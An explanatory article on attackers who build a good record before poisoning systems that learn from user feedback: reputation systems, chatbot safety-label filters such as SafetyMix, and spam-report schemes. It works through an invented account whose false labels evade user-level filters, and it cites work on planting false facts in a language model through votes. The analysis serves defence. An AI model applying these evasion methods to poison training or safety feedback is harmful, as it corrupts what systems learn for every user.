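# Strategic adversaries who build trust before poisoning a learning system

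## How a good record becomes a means of attack

Many computer programs keep learning after their release, and much of what they learn comes from their users. People who press the "report spam" button teach a mail filter what spam looks like. Shoppers rate sellers, and the marketplace turns the ratings into scores that influence later shoppers. Chatbot users vote answers up or down, and the developer trains the next version on the votes. Volunteers and paid workers label messages as "safe" or "unsafe". These reports, ratings, votes and labels are all feedback, which means judgements by one user that change how the system treats everyone else.

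To train a model on labels, a developer collects messages, each paired with the label a user gave it. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match those labels as closely as possible. The model then sorts new messages that nobody has labelled. Because the algorithm treats sincere and false labels the same way, the model will let a certain kind of insult through if enough people have marked it as safe.

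Poisoning means feeding a learning system false data or feedback so that it learns what the attacker wants. The US government's standards institute, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack by someone who controls part of the training data and inserts or alters samples in it. Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input so that an already trained model misjudges it. According to NIST, researchers found the first poisoning attacks in security software, in 2006 against programs that write signatures for recognising computer worms and in 2008 against spam filters. An attacker who works through ordinary feedback does not need to break into the system. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user could plant false facts in a language model for all its users, using only prompts and votes.

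### Why designers keep score of people

A single false label is hard to recognise. A user who marks an abusive message as safe may be lying, may have misread it, or may be less easily offended than most people. The same difficulty arises in *IPEK* (2026), a trust scheme for networks in which cars report road events to one another. When one car gives another a low trust value, the number looks the same whether the first car has just caught the second in a false report or has made the accusation up. The pattern across many ratings separates the two cases, because an honest witness disagrees with the other witnesses only about the few cars it has caught, while a colluding attacker disagrees with them systematically.

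Designers score users as well as single items. A user-level filter is a rule that keeps, drops or weights feedback according to everything its author has submitted. The crudest kind drops everyone whose past labels too often look wrong. Others adjust how much each user counts. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), each expert who supplies preferences gets a trust value, which rises when the expert's feedback agrees with what the model has learned so far and drifts towards zero when the feedback looks random. If an expert is consistently wrong, the value turns negative, and the method inverts that expert's answers before learning from them. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, found that chatbot filters did best in a variety of settings when they took account of users as well as single messages, because trolls tend to be repeat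 offenders.

All these methods assume that past conduct predicts future conduct. So do reputation systems, which score participants using feedback about how they have behaved. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, measure the success of such a system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future interactions. An attacker who understands the scoring can deliberately make their own score a poor predictor. Economists noticed this possibility well before computer scientists did. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites their finding that, when parties deal with each other repeatedly but cannot see each other's intentions, a party may benefit from building a reputation for being a type it is not. If a filter gives extra weight to feedback from users with a good record,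 it also gives extra weight to their false feedback.

### The forms of the attack

A *patient attacker* behaves honestly for a long time so that the system trusts it when it attacks. A reviewer might write accurate restaurant reviews for a year and then, in one weekend, praise a friend's filthy kitchen and pan its rivals. The contributor behind the XZ Utils backdoor did about two years of useful work on the compression software before the attack. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) simulates AI agents that rate one another, including "camouflage" agents that answer a set number of tasks correctly and every later task wrongly. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) point out that a seller who plans to leave the market loses nothing by ruining a good reputation, which makes this kind of attacker hard to deter.

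An *oscillating attacker*, or on-off attacker, alternates between honest and harmful behaviour to keep its trust high enough to continue. For example, a file-sharer might upload nine clean files for every infected one. The attacker in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) switches unpredictably and restores its trust just before it strikes again. Researchers use the term loosely. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) applies "on-off attack" to anyone who builds trust through honest behaviour and then turns malicious, which includes the patient attacker. The distinction matters because a patient attacker may use up its record in a single attack, whereas an oscillating attacker has to keep repairing its record.

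*Identity reset*, which most of the literature calls whitewashing, means abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Such's *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* gives the example of a music-site user whose recommendations are so bad that everyone now ignores them, so the user opens a new account and keeps recommending.

*Sybil identities* are multiple identities controlled by one attacker, as when a shopkeeper with nine accounts writes nine glowing reviews of the same shop. Verifying logins does not help because, as Such explains, a buyer can be certain of dealing with the account "seller1" without knowing that "seller2" belongs to the same person. The number of accounts matters because many systems judge each user's feedback by comparing it with everyone else's. In the simulation of AI agents, raters who slandered honest agents did almost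 no harm while they were a minority. As they approached half of all raters, the system misjudged nearly every honest agent.

*Stake mismatch* means earning trust in low-value dealings and exploiting it in high-value ones. For example, a seller ships a hundred phone cases as promised, then takes payment for a dozen laptops that do not exist. Kerr and Cohen call this value imbalance and trace it to systems that weight all reviews equally, whatever the size of the sale. A similar attack is possible when trust earned in one activity counts in another. *IPEK* describes cars that earn a high trust score by reporting road events correctly, then use it to give their dishonest ratings of other cars more weight.

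*Scoring delay* is the time between a piece of feedback taking effect and the system learning whether it was good. A seller who collects payment on Monday may have two weeks before the first buyer complains that nothing has arrived. Kerr and Cohen write that under some systems a seller can cheat "a virtually unlimited number of times" in that interval. They simulated sellers who were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15, then dropped their accounts and opened new ones, in a market where buyers discovered a fraud 14 days after the sale. This routine combines patience, scoring delay and identity reset, and attackers in general have no reason to use only one technique.

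### How the standard survey sorts them

Hoffman and colleagues wrote their survey about peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers deal with each other directly. They take a reputation system apart into its formulation (the rule that turns feedback into a score), its calculation (the algorithm that carries out the rule) and its dissemination (how the scores reach those who rely on them). They assume that all attackers are insiders with legitimate access, and they name five classes of attack:

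- Self-promoting: attackers falsely raise their own reputation.
- Whitewashing: attackers abuse the system, then use some weakness in it to repair their reputation.
- Slandering: attackers submit false reports to lower the reputation of others.
- Orchestrated: colluding attackers combine several of these strategies.
- Denial of service: attackers prevent the system from computing or distributing scores.

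The survey has no separate class for attackers who build trust before they attack. It discusses "traitors", who behave honestly first and attack later, under whitewashing, alongside people who swap accounts. It puts oscillation under orchestrated attacks, which teams carry out. One team behaves well, building its own reputation and slowing the decline of the other's, while the second team cheats. The teams switch roles when the cheating team's scores have fallen too low to be useful. A lone oscillating attacker therefore has no obvious class. Sybil identities are a tool used in several of the classes, and neither stake mismatch nor scoring delay is a class.

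Grouping traitors with account-swappers makes it harder to choose a defence. A high price for new accounts discourages people who need a new one every month, but does nothing to stop someone who opens one account and maintains it for a year. The 2007 version of the survey is more useful here because Hoffman and colleagues chart the weaknesses of about twenty systems, with separate columns for traitors and oscillation.

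### One account, two memories

An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. Call it the example account. Its owner labels messages as safe or unsafe for a filter that learns from users, and gives four correct labels a week for 50 weeks, 200 in all. In week 51 the owner submits 20 false labels, marking as safe a kind of abuse that the filter ought to block. Assume for now that the system can eventually tell which labels were right. (In practice it usually has to infer this from agreement with other users or with the model's own predictions.)

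Over the account's lifetime, 200 of 220 labels are correct, or 90.9%. An honest but slightly careless person who gets one label in eleven wrong would have the same score. Over the last 40 labels, which are the 20 false ones and the 20 from weeks 46 to 50, accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. If the owner then goes back to four correct labels a week, the two measures develop like this:

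| End of week | Lifetime accuracy | Accuracy over the last 40 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (before the attack) | 200/200 = 100% | 40/40 = 100% |
| 51 (after the attack) | 200/220 = 90.9% | 20/40 = 50% |
| 56 | 220/240 = 91.7% | 20/40 = 50% |
| 61 | 240/260 = 92.3% | 40/40 = 100% |

The attack barely changes the lifetime score. The short score reflects the attack immediately and for five weeks, but shows no trace of it by week 61. Every system of this kind faces this dilemma, because a long memory hides the attack and a short memory lets the attacker regain full trust quickly.

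Suppose the filter ignores any account whose accuracy falls below 80%. Under the lifetime rule, an account with 200 correct labels can submit 50 false ones without falling below the cut-off, and every four further correct labels allow one more. Under the 40-label rule, an account with a perfect record can submit only eight false labels, however many years it took to build that record, because the ninth lowers its accuracy to 77.5%. This rule allows much less damage, provided the system scores each label immediately. If scoring is delayed by a week, all 20 false labels take effect before the rule can act on any of them.

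Hoffman and colleagues write that when a score relies on long-term history and does not separate old actions from recent ones, an attacker can mount short attacks at little risk, because the earlier history will "heavily outweigh current actions". Some well-known designs had this weakness. EigenTrust, a reputation system for file-sharing networks, adds up all the votes ever cast about a user and gives old and new ones equal weight. CORE, a system for mobile networks, gave older observations more weight than new ones.

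CORE's designers wanted to keep an occasional recent lapse from ruining a sound participant's reputation. In a network, a faulty connection can make a well-behaved machine look like one that refuses to pass on data. With labels, honest users can look unreliable by chance. If honest users each get one label in ten wrong, about 1.5% of them at any given moment will have made nine or more mistakes in their last 40 labels, and the 80% rule will shut them out. Over 220 labels, practically none would fall below the line. A shorter memory therefore catches the example account sooner but also excludes more honest users. Where users report on each other, giving extra weight to recent bad behaviour can also let attackers drive out honest participants with false complaints, as Hoffman and colleagues note in the 2007 version.

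The example account's twenty labels in a week are five times its normal output, so a filter that tracked volume would have a clue that neither accuracy score provides. But the owner could easily avoid the spike by spreading the false labels over five weeks, at the usual four a week.

### What decides the outcome

How far an account like this one gets depends on the answers to four questions about the system it attacks.

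- How do users earn trust? If labels on obvious cases count as much as labels on hard ones, 50 weeks of good behaviour may cost the attacker a minute or two a week.
- How fast do they lose it? The length of the memory matters here, and so does the scoring delay, since no rule can react to an error that nobody has found yet.
- What can one betrayal do? Twenty false labels disappear in a pool of ten million. In a pool of a few hundred, with extra weight for trusted users, they may settle what the filter learns about a whole class of messages.
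- What does a new identity cost? Where a new account starts with as much influence as an old one, an attacker has no need of patience at all. Kerr and Cohen consider re-entry especially dangerous in systems that prefer unknown sellers to disreputable ones. Charging for entry makes a reset more expensive, but, as Such points out, a fee high enough to stop attackers may keep well-meaning newcomers away as well.

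## A chatbot filter that judges users by all their labels

In August 2022 Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. Users could rate the chatbot's messages with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Meta later used the ratings to train a new version. Many users were abusive or set out to test the system. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) classifies a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as standard otherwise. About a quarter of the first 227,637 conversations were adversarial by this definition.

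User-level filtering for chatbots dates to 2022, when Ju and colleagues, also at Meta, asked how a chatbot could learn from helpful users while ignoring "trolls". Their classifier has 128 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, so the differences between their filters matter more than the error rates.

### Helpers and trolls

Real feedback doesn't come with a record of who was lying, so Ju and colleagues built SafetyMix, a benchmark that combines real messages with invented users. The messages came from a pool of 30,000 that crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) had written for an earlier safety study. Half of the pool was ordinary messages, and in the other half the writers tried to make classification difficult, for instance by writing abuse without swear words. About a tenth of the pool was unsafe.

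For each run, the researchers drew 200 messages for training and another 24 for validation, mainly to decide when to stop training. Each simulated user received about ten messages, and half of the users were trolls. The test set contained 1,000 correctly labelled messages, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. The score averages the classifier's accuracy on safe messages with its accuracy on unsafe ones, so a classifier that labels everything safe gets 50% rather than 90%.

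The benchmark has seven types of user:

- Helpers label ordinary messages correctly.
- Standard trolls label ordinary messages and flip 80% of the labels.
- Master trolls flip 80% of the labels too, but on difficult messages.
- Lazy trolls choose at random 80% of the time, so about 40% of their labels are wrong.
- Safe trolls call everything safe.
- Unsafe trolls call everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls submit only difficult, unsafe messages and call all of them safe.

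### From single labels to whole users

A filter needs some estimate of the correct label before it can call a user's label suspicious. Ju and colleagues get one from cross-validation, in which a model predicts the labels of messages that it did not train on:

1. Split the training messages into parts. In the code on their project page, Ju and colleagues use three.
2. Train a model on two parts and let it predict the labels in the third. Repeat this until every message has a prediction.
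3. Compare each prediction with the user's label, and count a mismatch as a disagreement.
4. Remove suspicious labels and train a new model on the rest. Use that model to clean the validation messages in the same way, then train the final classifier.

Holding messages back matters because a model that has trained on a false label may simply reproduce it.

The simplest rule in step 4 removes every label that the model disagrees with, whoever submitted it. *User removal* discards everything a user submitted if the model disagrees with more than a threshold share, θ, of that user's labels. *User-and-label removal* applies the same test, possibly with a more lenient threshold, and then also removes disputed labels from the remaining users.

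The *soft score* avoids a verdict on the whole user. Each label x gets the score

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(U(x) \ x)

where f(x) is the probability that the held-out model assigns to the user's chosen label. If the model gives a message a 90% chance of being unsafe and the user marks it safe, f is 0.1. U(x) \ x is the set of all the user's other labels, and g is the average of f over that set. The filter deletes labels whose score falls below a cut-off. The developer sets α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the label itself counts, and at α = 0 only the user's record. (The paper's discussion of its results has these two ends the wrong way round. The formula is the better guide.)

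### What the filters achieved

The table gives the final classifier's error rate, in per cent, for each type of troll. "Perfect removal" is a filter given a list of the false labels in advance.

| Users in the training data | No filter | Single-label removal | User removal | User-and-label removal | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
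| Half standard trolls | 31 | 19 | 23 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Half master trolls | 29 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Half lazy trolls | 16 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Half safe trolls | 21 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
| Half unsafe trolls | 22 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 21 | 5 |
| Half gaslight trolls | 21 | 31 | 38 | 28 | 30 | 5 |

Ju and colleagues report an advantage for user-based methods. It is clear for user-and-label removal, which cuts the error caused by standard trolls from 31% to 12%. But user removal alone never beat single-label removal, and it did worse against four types of troll. It discards the fifth of a standard troll's labels that are correct along with the rest, and with only 200 training messages, losing them hurts accuracy considerably.

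The filtering also removes honest users and correct labels. With no trolls, user removal raised the error from 4% to 6% because it threw out helpers. Against standard trolls, the most successful rule, user-and-label removal, found 83% of the false labels, but nearly half of the labels it deleted were correct.

### Gaslight trolls

Every filter in the table made the damage from gaslight trolls worse. A rough count suggests the cause is an imbalance in the unsafe messages. If the helpers' half of the data keeps the pool's 10% share of unsafe messages, it contains about ten with the right label, while the trolls' half contains about a hundred with the wrong one. The held-out models therefore learn how to treat difficult abuse mostly from the trolls, and their predictions tend to match the trolls' labels and contradict the helpers'. Ju and colleagues also suspect the imbalance, since the training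 data had no correctly labelled examples of such abuse. Single-label removal found only 12% of the false labels here, and 71% of what it deleted was honest.

User removal deleted 63% of the trolls' labels and none from other users, yet the error rose from 21% to 38%. The paper does not explain why. Cleaning the validation messages may have contributed, because a model that had learned from the remaining false labels was used to choose which of the 24 to keep.

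The gaslight troll is the closest of the seven types to the example account in week 51, but the troll has no earlier record of correct labels.

### Evidence from real users

Ju and colleagues also tried the soft score on 527 messages that people had written in 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3. Three crowdworkers decided by majority vote whether each message was a good response. Using an existing safety classifier without further training, the researchers compared its output for each message alone with a soft score that included the same person's other messages. The soft score identified the poor messages more accurately at several values of α.

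This supports the claim that rude people tend to be rude repeatedly, but it is weak evidence about feedback because the people in this sample had supplied messages but no labels. Xu and colleagues tested feedback more directly by applying user removal to 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. They used the reactions to train a reward model, which predicts whether people will consider a reply good. Filtering raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 judgements from crowdworkers instead gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered reactions to those judgements gave 89.2%. Crowdworkers also labelled the test data, which probably favoured models trained on crowdworkers' judgements, but the gain from filtering is still small compared with the gain from recruiting and checking the raters.

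The same data suggest that users' bad behavior in conversation is a poor predictor of bad feedback. Crowdworkers agreed with 91.7% of the thumbs-up reactions in standard conversations and 80.9% in adversarial ones, and Xu and colleagues infer that much of the feedback from adversarial conversations was genuine. Sincere people also often disagree. Across all conversations, the crowdworkers rejected about one in ten of the messages that users had liked and approved of about half of those they had called nonsensical. A filter that discards users for modest disagreement would therefore lose many honest ones.

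### How the example account fares

None of the trolls in SafetyMix times its attack. Ju and colleagues call trolls that mislabel only some of their data "part-time", but these trolls mislabel at the same rate from the first label to the last. The filters also ignore the order in which labels arrive. The researchers say they did not study repeated cycles of learning, which a patient attacker depends on.

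If the held-out model predicts all 220 of the example account's messages correctly, it disagrees with only the 20 false labels, or 9.1% of the total. Ju and colleagues do not give their value of θ, but a usable threshold could hardly be that low. In SafetyMix a user has about ten labels, so a single disagreement is 10%. The held-out models also make mistakes. When trolls supply half the data, an unfiltered model has an error rate of up to 31%, and it would disagree with a similar share of an honest user's labels. User removal therefore lets the example account through.

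User-and-label removal then checks the 20 false labels one by one, and the attacker's long record doesn't protect them. The result depends on how other people have labelled the same kind of abuse. If the filter has plenty of correct examples, it will delete most of the false labels. If the abuse is new or rare, the attacker may have supplied most of the evidence. When the data is split into three parts, the model that judges each false label will have trained on about 13 of the other 19.

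Under the soft score the record does protect the attacker. Let α be 0.5, and let f be 0.9 for a label that matches the model's prediction and 0.1 for one that does not. For an account that only lies, a false label scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. For the example account, the other 219 labels consist of 200 correct ones and 19 false ones, so a false label scores

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (200 × 0.9 + 19 × 0.1) / 219 ≈ 0.47.

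Other accounts provide a comparison:

| Account | Score of a label that the model disputes |
|---|---|
| Only false labels | 0.10 |
| 40 correct labels, then 20 false | 0.37 |
| The example account: 200 correct, then 20 false | 0.47 |
| Honest newcomer with ten labels, two of which the model wrongly disputes | 0.46 |
| Honest newcomer with ten labels, one of which the model wrongly disputes | 0.50 |

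A cut-off of 0.48 would remove the example account's false labels, but it would also remove both disputed labels from the honest newcomer in the fourth row. No cut-off can remove the false labels and keep the newcomer's, because the false labels score slightly higher. A developer who had tuned the filter on standard trolls would also have little reason to set the cut-off so high. When a standard troll flips eight of its ten labels, the false ones score about 0.19 and the correct ones about 0.54, so any cut-off between those values separates them.

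An account's first correct labels do the most to protect its false ones. Forty correct labels raise a false label's score from 0.10 to 0.37, and the next 160 add only 0.10. If the account has 20 false labels, their score stays below 0.50 no matter how many correct labels it adds. Giving the account's record more weight raises that limit. At α = 0.2, the example account's false labels score 0.68.

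A developer could instead run the filter on each week's labels separately. The account's disagreement with the model would then be 100% in week 51. But in a normal week of four labels, one honest mistake would count as 25% disagreement, which is the short-memory problem again.

### Modelling each rater

Cross-validation relies on most of the training data being honest. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, tried to avoid that assumption by borrowing a method from the automated scoring of school essays. Several graders mark each essay, and a statistical model estimates how each grader tends to mark. For chatbot feedback, several users label each message, and the method uses only the pattern of labels, not the text.

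The model, a latent class analysis, assumes that the messages fall into two groups, and that each user has one probability of labeling messages in the first group "safe" and another for messages in the second. Starting from a guess, the fitting algorithm uses the users' estimated tendencies to sort the messages, re-estimates the tendencies from the sorted messages, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The algorithm does not identify which group is safe, so Ilagan assumes it is the larger one, since any decent chatbot should produce safe messages more than half the time.

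A consistent liar is useful to such a model. A troll who flips 95% of labels is 19 times as likely to label an unsafe message "safe" as to label a safe one "safe" (0.95 against 0.05), so the model can take the label to mean the opposite. A troll who labels at random 95% of the time is right on 52.5% of messages, so its labels give the model almost no information.

Ilagan tested the method on 200 messages, each labelled by five of 50 simulated users. Either 50% or 90% of the users were trolls. When 90% were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, the method recovered the true labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. When 90% labelled at random instead, it was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the vote. Ilagan lacked the computing resources to run the cross-validation filters for comparison.

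The design has two features that would help against the example account. One is that it assigns messages to users at random. SafetyMix users supply both the message and the label, which lets a gaslight troll flood the data with difficult abuse. Under random assignment, an attacker must wait for the right kind of message to arrive, and four other people will label it too.

The other is that the model estimates each user's accuracy separately for safe and unsafe messages. Suppose that 20 of the example account's first 200 messages were unsafe. By the end of week 51, the owner has marked all 180 safe messages as safe, but also 20 of the 40 unsafe ones. Lifetime accuracy is still 90.9%. But a "safe" label from this account is only twice as likely on a safe message as on an unsafe one, compared with 19 times as likely for a helper with a 5% error rate. If the model estimates these accuracies correctly,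 one helper who says "unsafe" easily outweighs the attacker.

The method requires more work from honest users because it needs five labels for every message. It also has to exclude anyone who has used only one of the two labels. This removes safe trolls and gaslight trolls, but if a tenth of all messages are unsafe, a perfectly accurate user who labels 20 messages has a 12% chance of never seeing an unsafe one and being excluded too. Estimating reliability also does not remove the incentive to attack. According to *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021), methods that weight workers by estimated reliability are vulnerable to malicious workers who choose their answers carefully.

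The model also can't represent a change in behaviour, because each user's probabilities are fixed. Suppose a rater labels 100 messages correctly and then flips the next 100. Either half would be excellent evidence on its own, but the rater's average accuracy is 50%, so the model would treat all 200 labels as coin tosses. The example account's ratio of two is a similar average. It undervalues 50 weeks of good labels and still counts the false ones as mild evidence that the abuse is safe.

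### Honest raters change too

Researchers who study exam marking have long known that graders become stricter or more lenient over hours or days. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) gives each rater a separate severity for every period. Each severity follows a normal distribution centred on the rater's previous one, with a standard deviation that measures how much that rater drifts.

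Uto's model, which lets a rater's severity change over time, could replace the fixed probabilities in a model like Ilagan's, but it suits gradual changes such as tiredness better than a sudden betrayal. In its default setting, a typical rater's severity moves by about 0.14 from one period to the next, on a scale where raters' initial severities have a standard deviation of 1. A sudden jump of two units would be almost 15 times the usual step. The model can accommodate the jump by estimating a larger drift for that rater, but it would then also treat the 50 steady weeks as unstable.

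Work on reliability that changes over time goes back at least to *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010), which tracked annotators' accuracy without knowing the correct answers. Researchers usually explain such changes without assuming malice. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) lists practice, outdated knowledge and turnover among the labellers. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelling tweets sped up from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, and gave the same label in increasingly long runs.

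Some honest workers' records look like attacks. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 simple images. Only 18 became more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half. One of them was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, as a patient attacker would. Another fell to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then recovered completely, as an oscillating attacker would. Mou and colleagues attribute such changes to fatigue or lapses of attention.

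Test questions with known answers did not reliably expose these declines. Nine of the 18 workers passed the dataset's attention checks, including the one with the temporary collapse, who got nine out of ten right. With ten checks spread over 200 images, a lapse of 20 images may include only one check. An attacker who can recognise the checks can pass them all.

Mou and colleagues then trained a system that decides, for each image, whether to rely on a classifier or a human, taking the person's recent results into account. With a simulated expert whose accuracy followed that of the sharply declining worker, this raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. Most of the gain came from learning the typical course of that worker's session beforehand. Withholding all feedback on whether the expert's recent answers were right lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. An attacker who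 betrays the system for the first time has left no earlier pattern to learn, so only that feedback could help. When the researchers added a temporary drop in the expert's accuracy that was absent from the training data, the feedback improved the system's accuracy by up to 0.58 points.

Over longer periods the swings can be much larger. In *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) published six million labels given by 2,413 workers on a commercial platform over about six months. In some batches of tasks, a worker's accuracy differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The example account's score over its last 40 labels falls by 50 points in week 51, so a rule that treats such a fall as proof of malice would also flag some of these workers. Part of the variation comes from the tasks, since accuracy differed between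 types of task, such as comparing gestures and comparing faces.

The kind of error may be a better clue than the number of errors. A tired worker makes mistakes on whatever comes next, while the example account errs on one kind of abuse and always in the same direction. However, a reviewer who does not recognise a particular slur will produce the same pattern without meaning any harm. Comparison with other raters would normally help, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, which averaging would not cancel. They include a plan for testing this.

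All of these checks require a record of who gave each label, which developers do not always have. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to reliable annotators when training a language model. One of its two datasets, HelpSteer2, does not identify the annotators, so the method used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the person who gave it.

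## Spam filters that learn from users' reports

E-mail providers have collected this kind of feedback for longer than chatbot developers, and on a much larger scale. In *Trusting Spam Reporters*, Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009) studied a sample of about 1.5 million spam reports a day from a large e-mail provider.

*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes two ways Google used the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Google combined the clicks with automatic classifications to keep running counts of spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as an internet address or a domain. It turned these counts into a reputation score for the sender, and immediately labelled mail from the worst sources as spam. It also used the clicks as training examples for the system that learned new filtering rules. A false "not spam" report can therefore both improve a spammer's reputation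 and teach the filter to accept similar messages.

Honest users do little to counter such reports. According to Taylor and colleagues, people report only the filter's mistakes, and many rarely look in their spam folder. Zheleva and colleagues counted about 30,000 "not spam" reports a day, one for every 50 spam reports. Once the filter puts a message in the spam folder, honest recipients have no reason to report it as spam, so the spammer's accounts may submit nearly all the reports on it.

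### Mass voting and stolen accounts

Bursztein (2018) reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them worked.

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, had already found the practice in four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. Spammers used bots to make compromised accounts vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the spammers' internet addresses keep sending for longer. To find these accounts, the researchers used clustering, which groups accounts that behave alike instead of judging each one separately. Their method detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive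 rate of 0.17%. They rate it as nearly ten times more effective than existing clustering methods, which were designed to find bots that send spam. In a dissertation from the same year, *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, Ramachandran explains that coordination is a useful clue because a bot cannot act independently of the other bots in its network.

An attacker can also steal an account and use the record its owner has built up, instead of spending time building one. Sirivianos, Yang and Kim (2009) warn in *SocialFilter* that attackers may compromise honest reporters after they join a system, and Bursztein describes black-market forums that routinely sell accounts. If a thief had taken over the example account at the start of week 51, its labels would look the same as if the owner had planned the attack from the beginning. Clustering might expose the thief, but only if many other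 accounts voted the same way.

Bursztein recommends limiting the number of training examples that each user can contribute, or giving a user's reports less weight as their number grows. Under either rule, an attacker gains no weight by first building a record of honest reports. If a user's nth report counted 1/n as much as the first, the example account's 20 false labels (its 201st to 220th) would together carry about a tenth of the weight of a newcomer's first report. But 20 false labels from 20 new accounts would carry more than 200 times as much weight as those from the example account. A rule like this encourages attackers to reset their identities or create Sybil identities, and it also discounts reports from the most diligent honest users.

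Bursztein also advises testing every retrained filter before release. The developer compares its decisions with the old filter's on the same traffic, and checks that it still handles a curated set of attacks and normal messages correctly. A good reporting record doesn't protect an attacker here, because these tests examine the filter and not the reporters. But a curated set can reveal damage only on the kinds of message it contains, and an attacker may target a new kind.

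### Cloudmark's trusted reporters

The anti-spam company Cloudmark went further and scored the reporters themselves, in a design that dates from 2003. O'Donnell and Prakash, in *Applying Collaborative Anti-Spam Techniques to the Anti-Virus Problem*, explain how it works:

1. A program on the user's computer reduces each incoming message to a fingerprint, a short code meant to stay the same when a spammer makes small changes to the text. The program looks the fingerprint up in a catalogue of known spam.
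2. If the catalogue has no match and the user considers the message spam, the program nominates the fingerprint.
3. Cloudmark's trust evaluation system watches the nominations. When enough trusted users have submitted the same fingerprint, it goes into the catalogue.

Users gain trust by identifying spam correctly and promptly, and lose it by reporting wrongly. The company's patent, *Method and apparatus to block spam based on spam reports* (Prakash, 2008), defines accuracy as agreement with other users. The system may ignore reports from users with low trust factors. It may also remove a message from the list of known spam if enough people report that it is legitimate. Prakash expects that a spammer who tries to exploit this will end up with a low trust factor "over time".

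It is unclear how long this would take, because neither publication gives a formula for trust or describes a test against dishonest reporters. O'Donnell and Prakash's results mainly concern speed. For example, 80% of the new virus fingerprints that Cloudmark's users identified were still unknown to ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program.

### A published rule for gaining and losing trust

Zheleva and colleagues describe a similar scheme in full. It groups nearly identical messages into campaigns and gives each user a trust score, T, between 0 and 1. The system adds up the trust scores of users who report a campaign as spam, counting only users above a trust threshold, and labels the campaign as spam if the total is high enough.

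The system then rewards some of the first people who reported the campaign:

new T = T + α(1 − T)

A user who marks a message as "not spam" after the trusted group has recognised it as spam receives a penalty:

new T = T − βT

The developer sets α and β between 0 and 1. Users can earn at most one reward per period, such as a day, but they receive a penalty for every wrong "not spam" report. If α is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9, a new user with a score of zero needs rewards on 22 days to become trusted. If β is 0.9, a single penalty cuts the score from 0.9 to 0.09.

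For a test on 30 days of real reports, the researchers chose looser settings: α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and a trust threshold of 0.3. A newcomer could pass that threshold with two rewarded days, and a fully trusted user could receive one penalty and stay above it. A combined group of 34,803 trusted users, fewer than 1% of the provider's accounts, reported 43.8% of the spam campaigns that had got past the existing filter. That share applies when one trusted report is enough, and it dropped significantly when the system required more. Trusted users were also faster, sending 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the spam, compared with 83.5% for everyone else.

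This test provides little evidence about attackers. The researchers say there were few penalties because nobody was trying to cheat the system. They also could not measure how much legitimate mail the scheme would have blocked, because nobody had established which of the remaining messages were legitimate.

They therefore simulated 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. Seventy per cent of the malicious users' reports were false "not spam" reports, and the rest were correct spam reports. Honest users also made mistakes, with 20% of their reports wrongly marking spam as legitimate. The trust threshold was 0.9. These are four of the nine combinations of settings that they tried:

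| α (reward) | β (penalty) | Attackers' share of the trusted group | Share of honest users in the trusted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |

The scoring achieved almost nothing in the last row, since attackers made up 15% of all users to begin with. Zheleva and colleagues recommend a low α and a high β, but the first row shows that more than a fifth of honest users then don't count.

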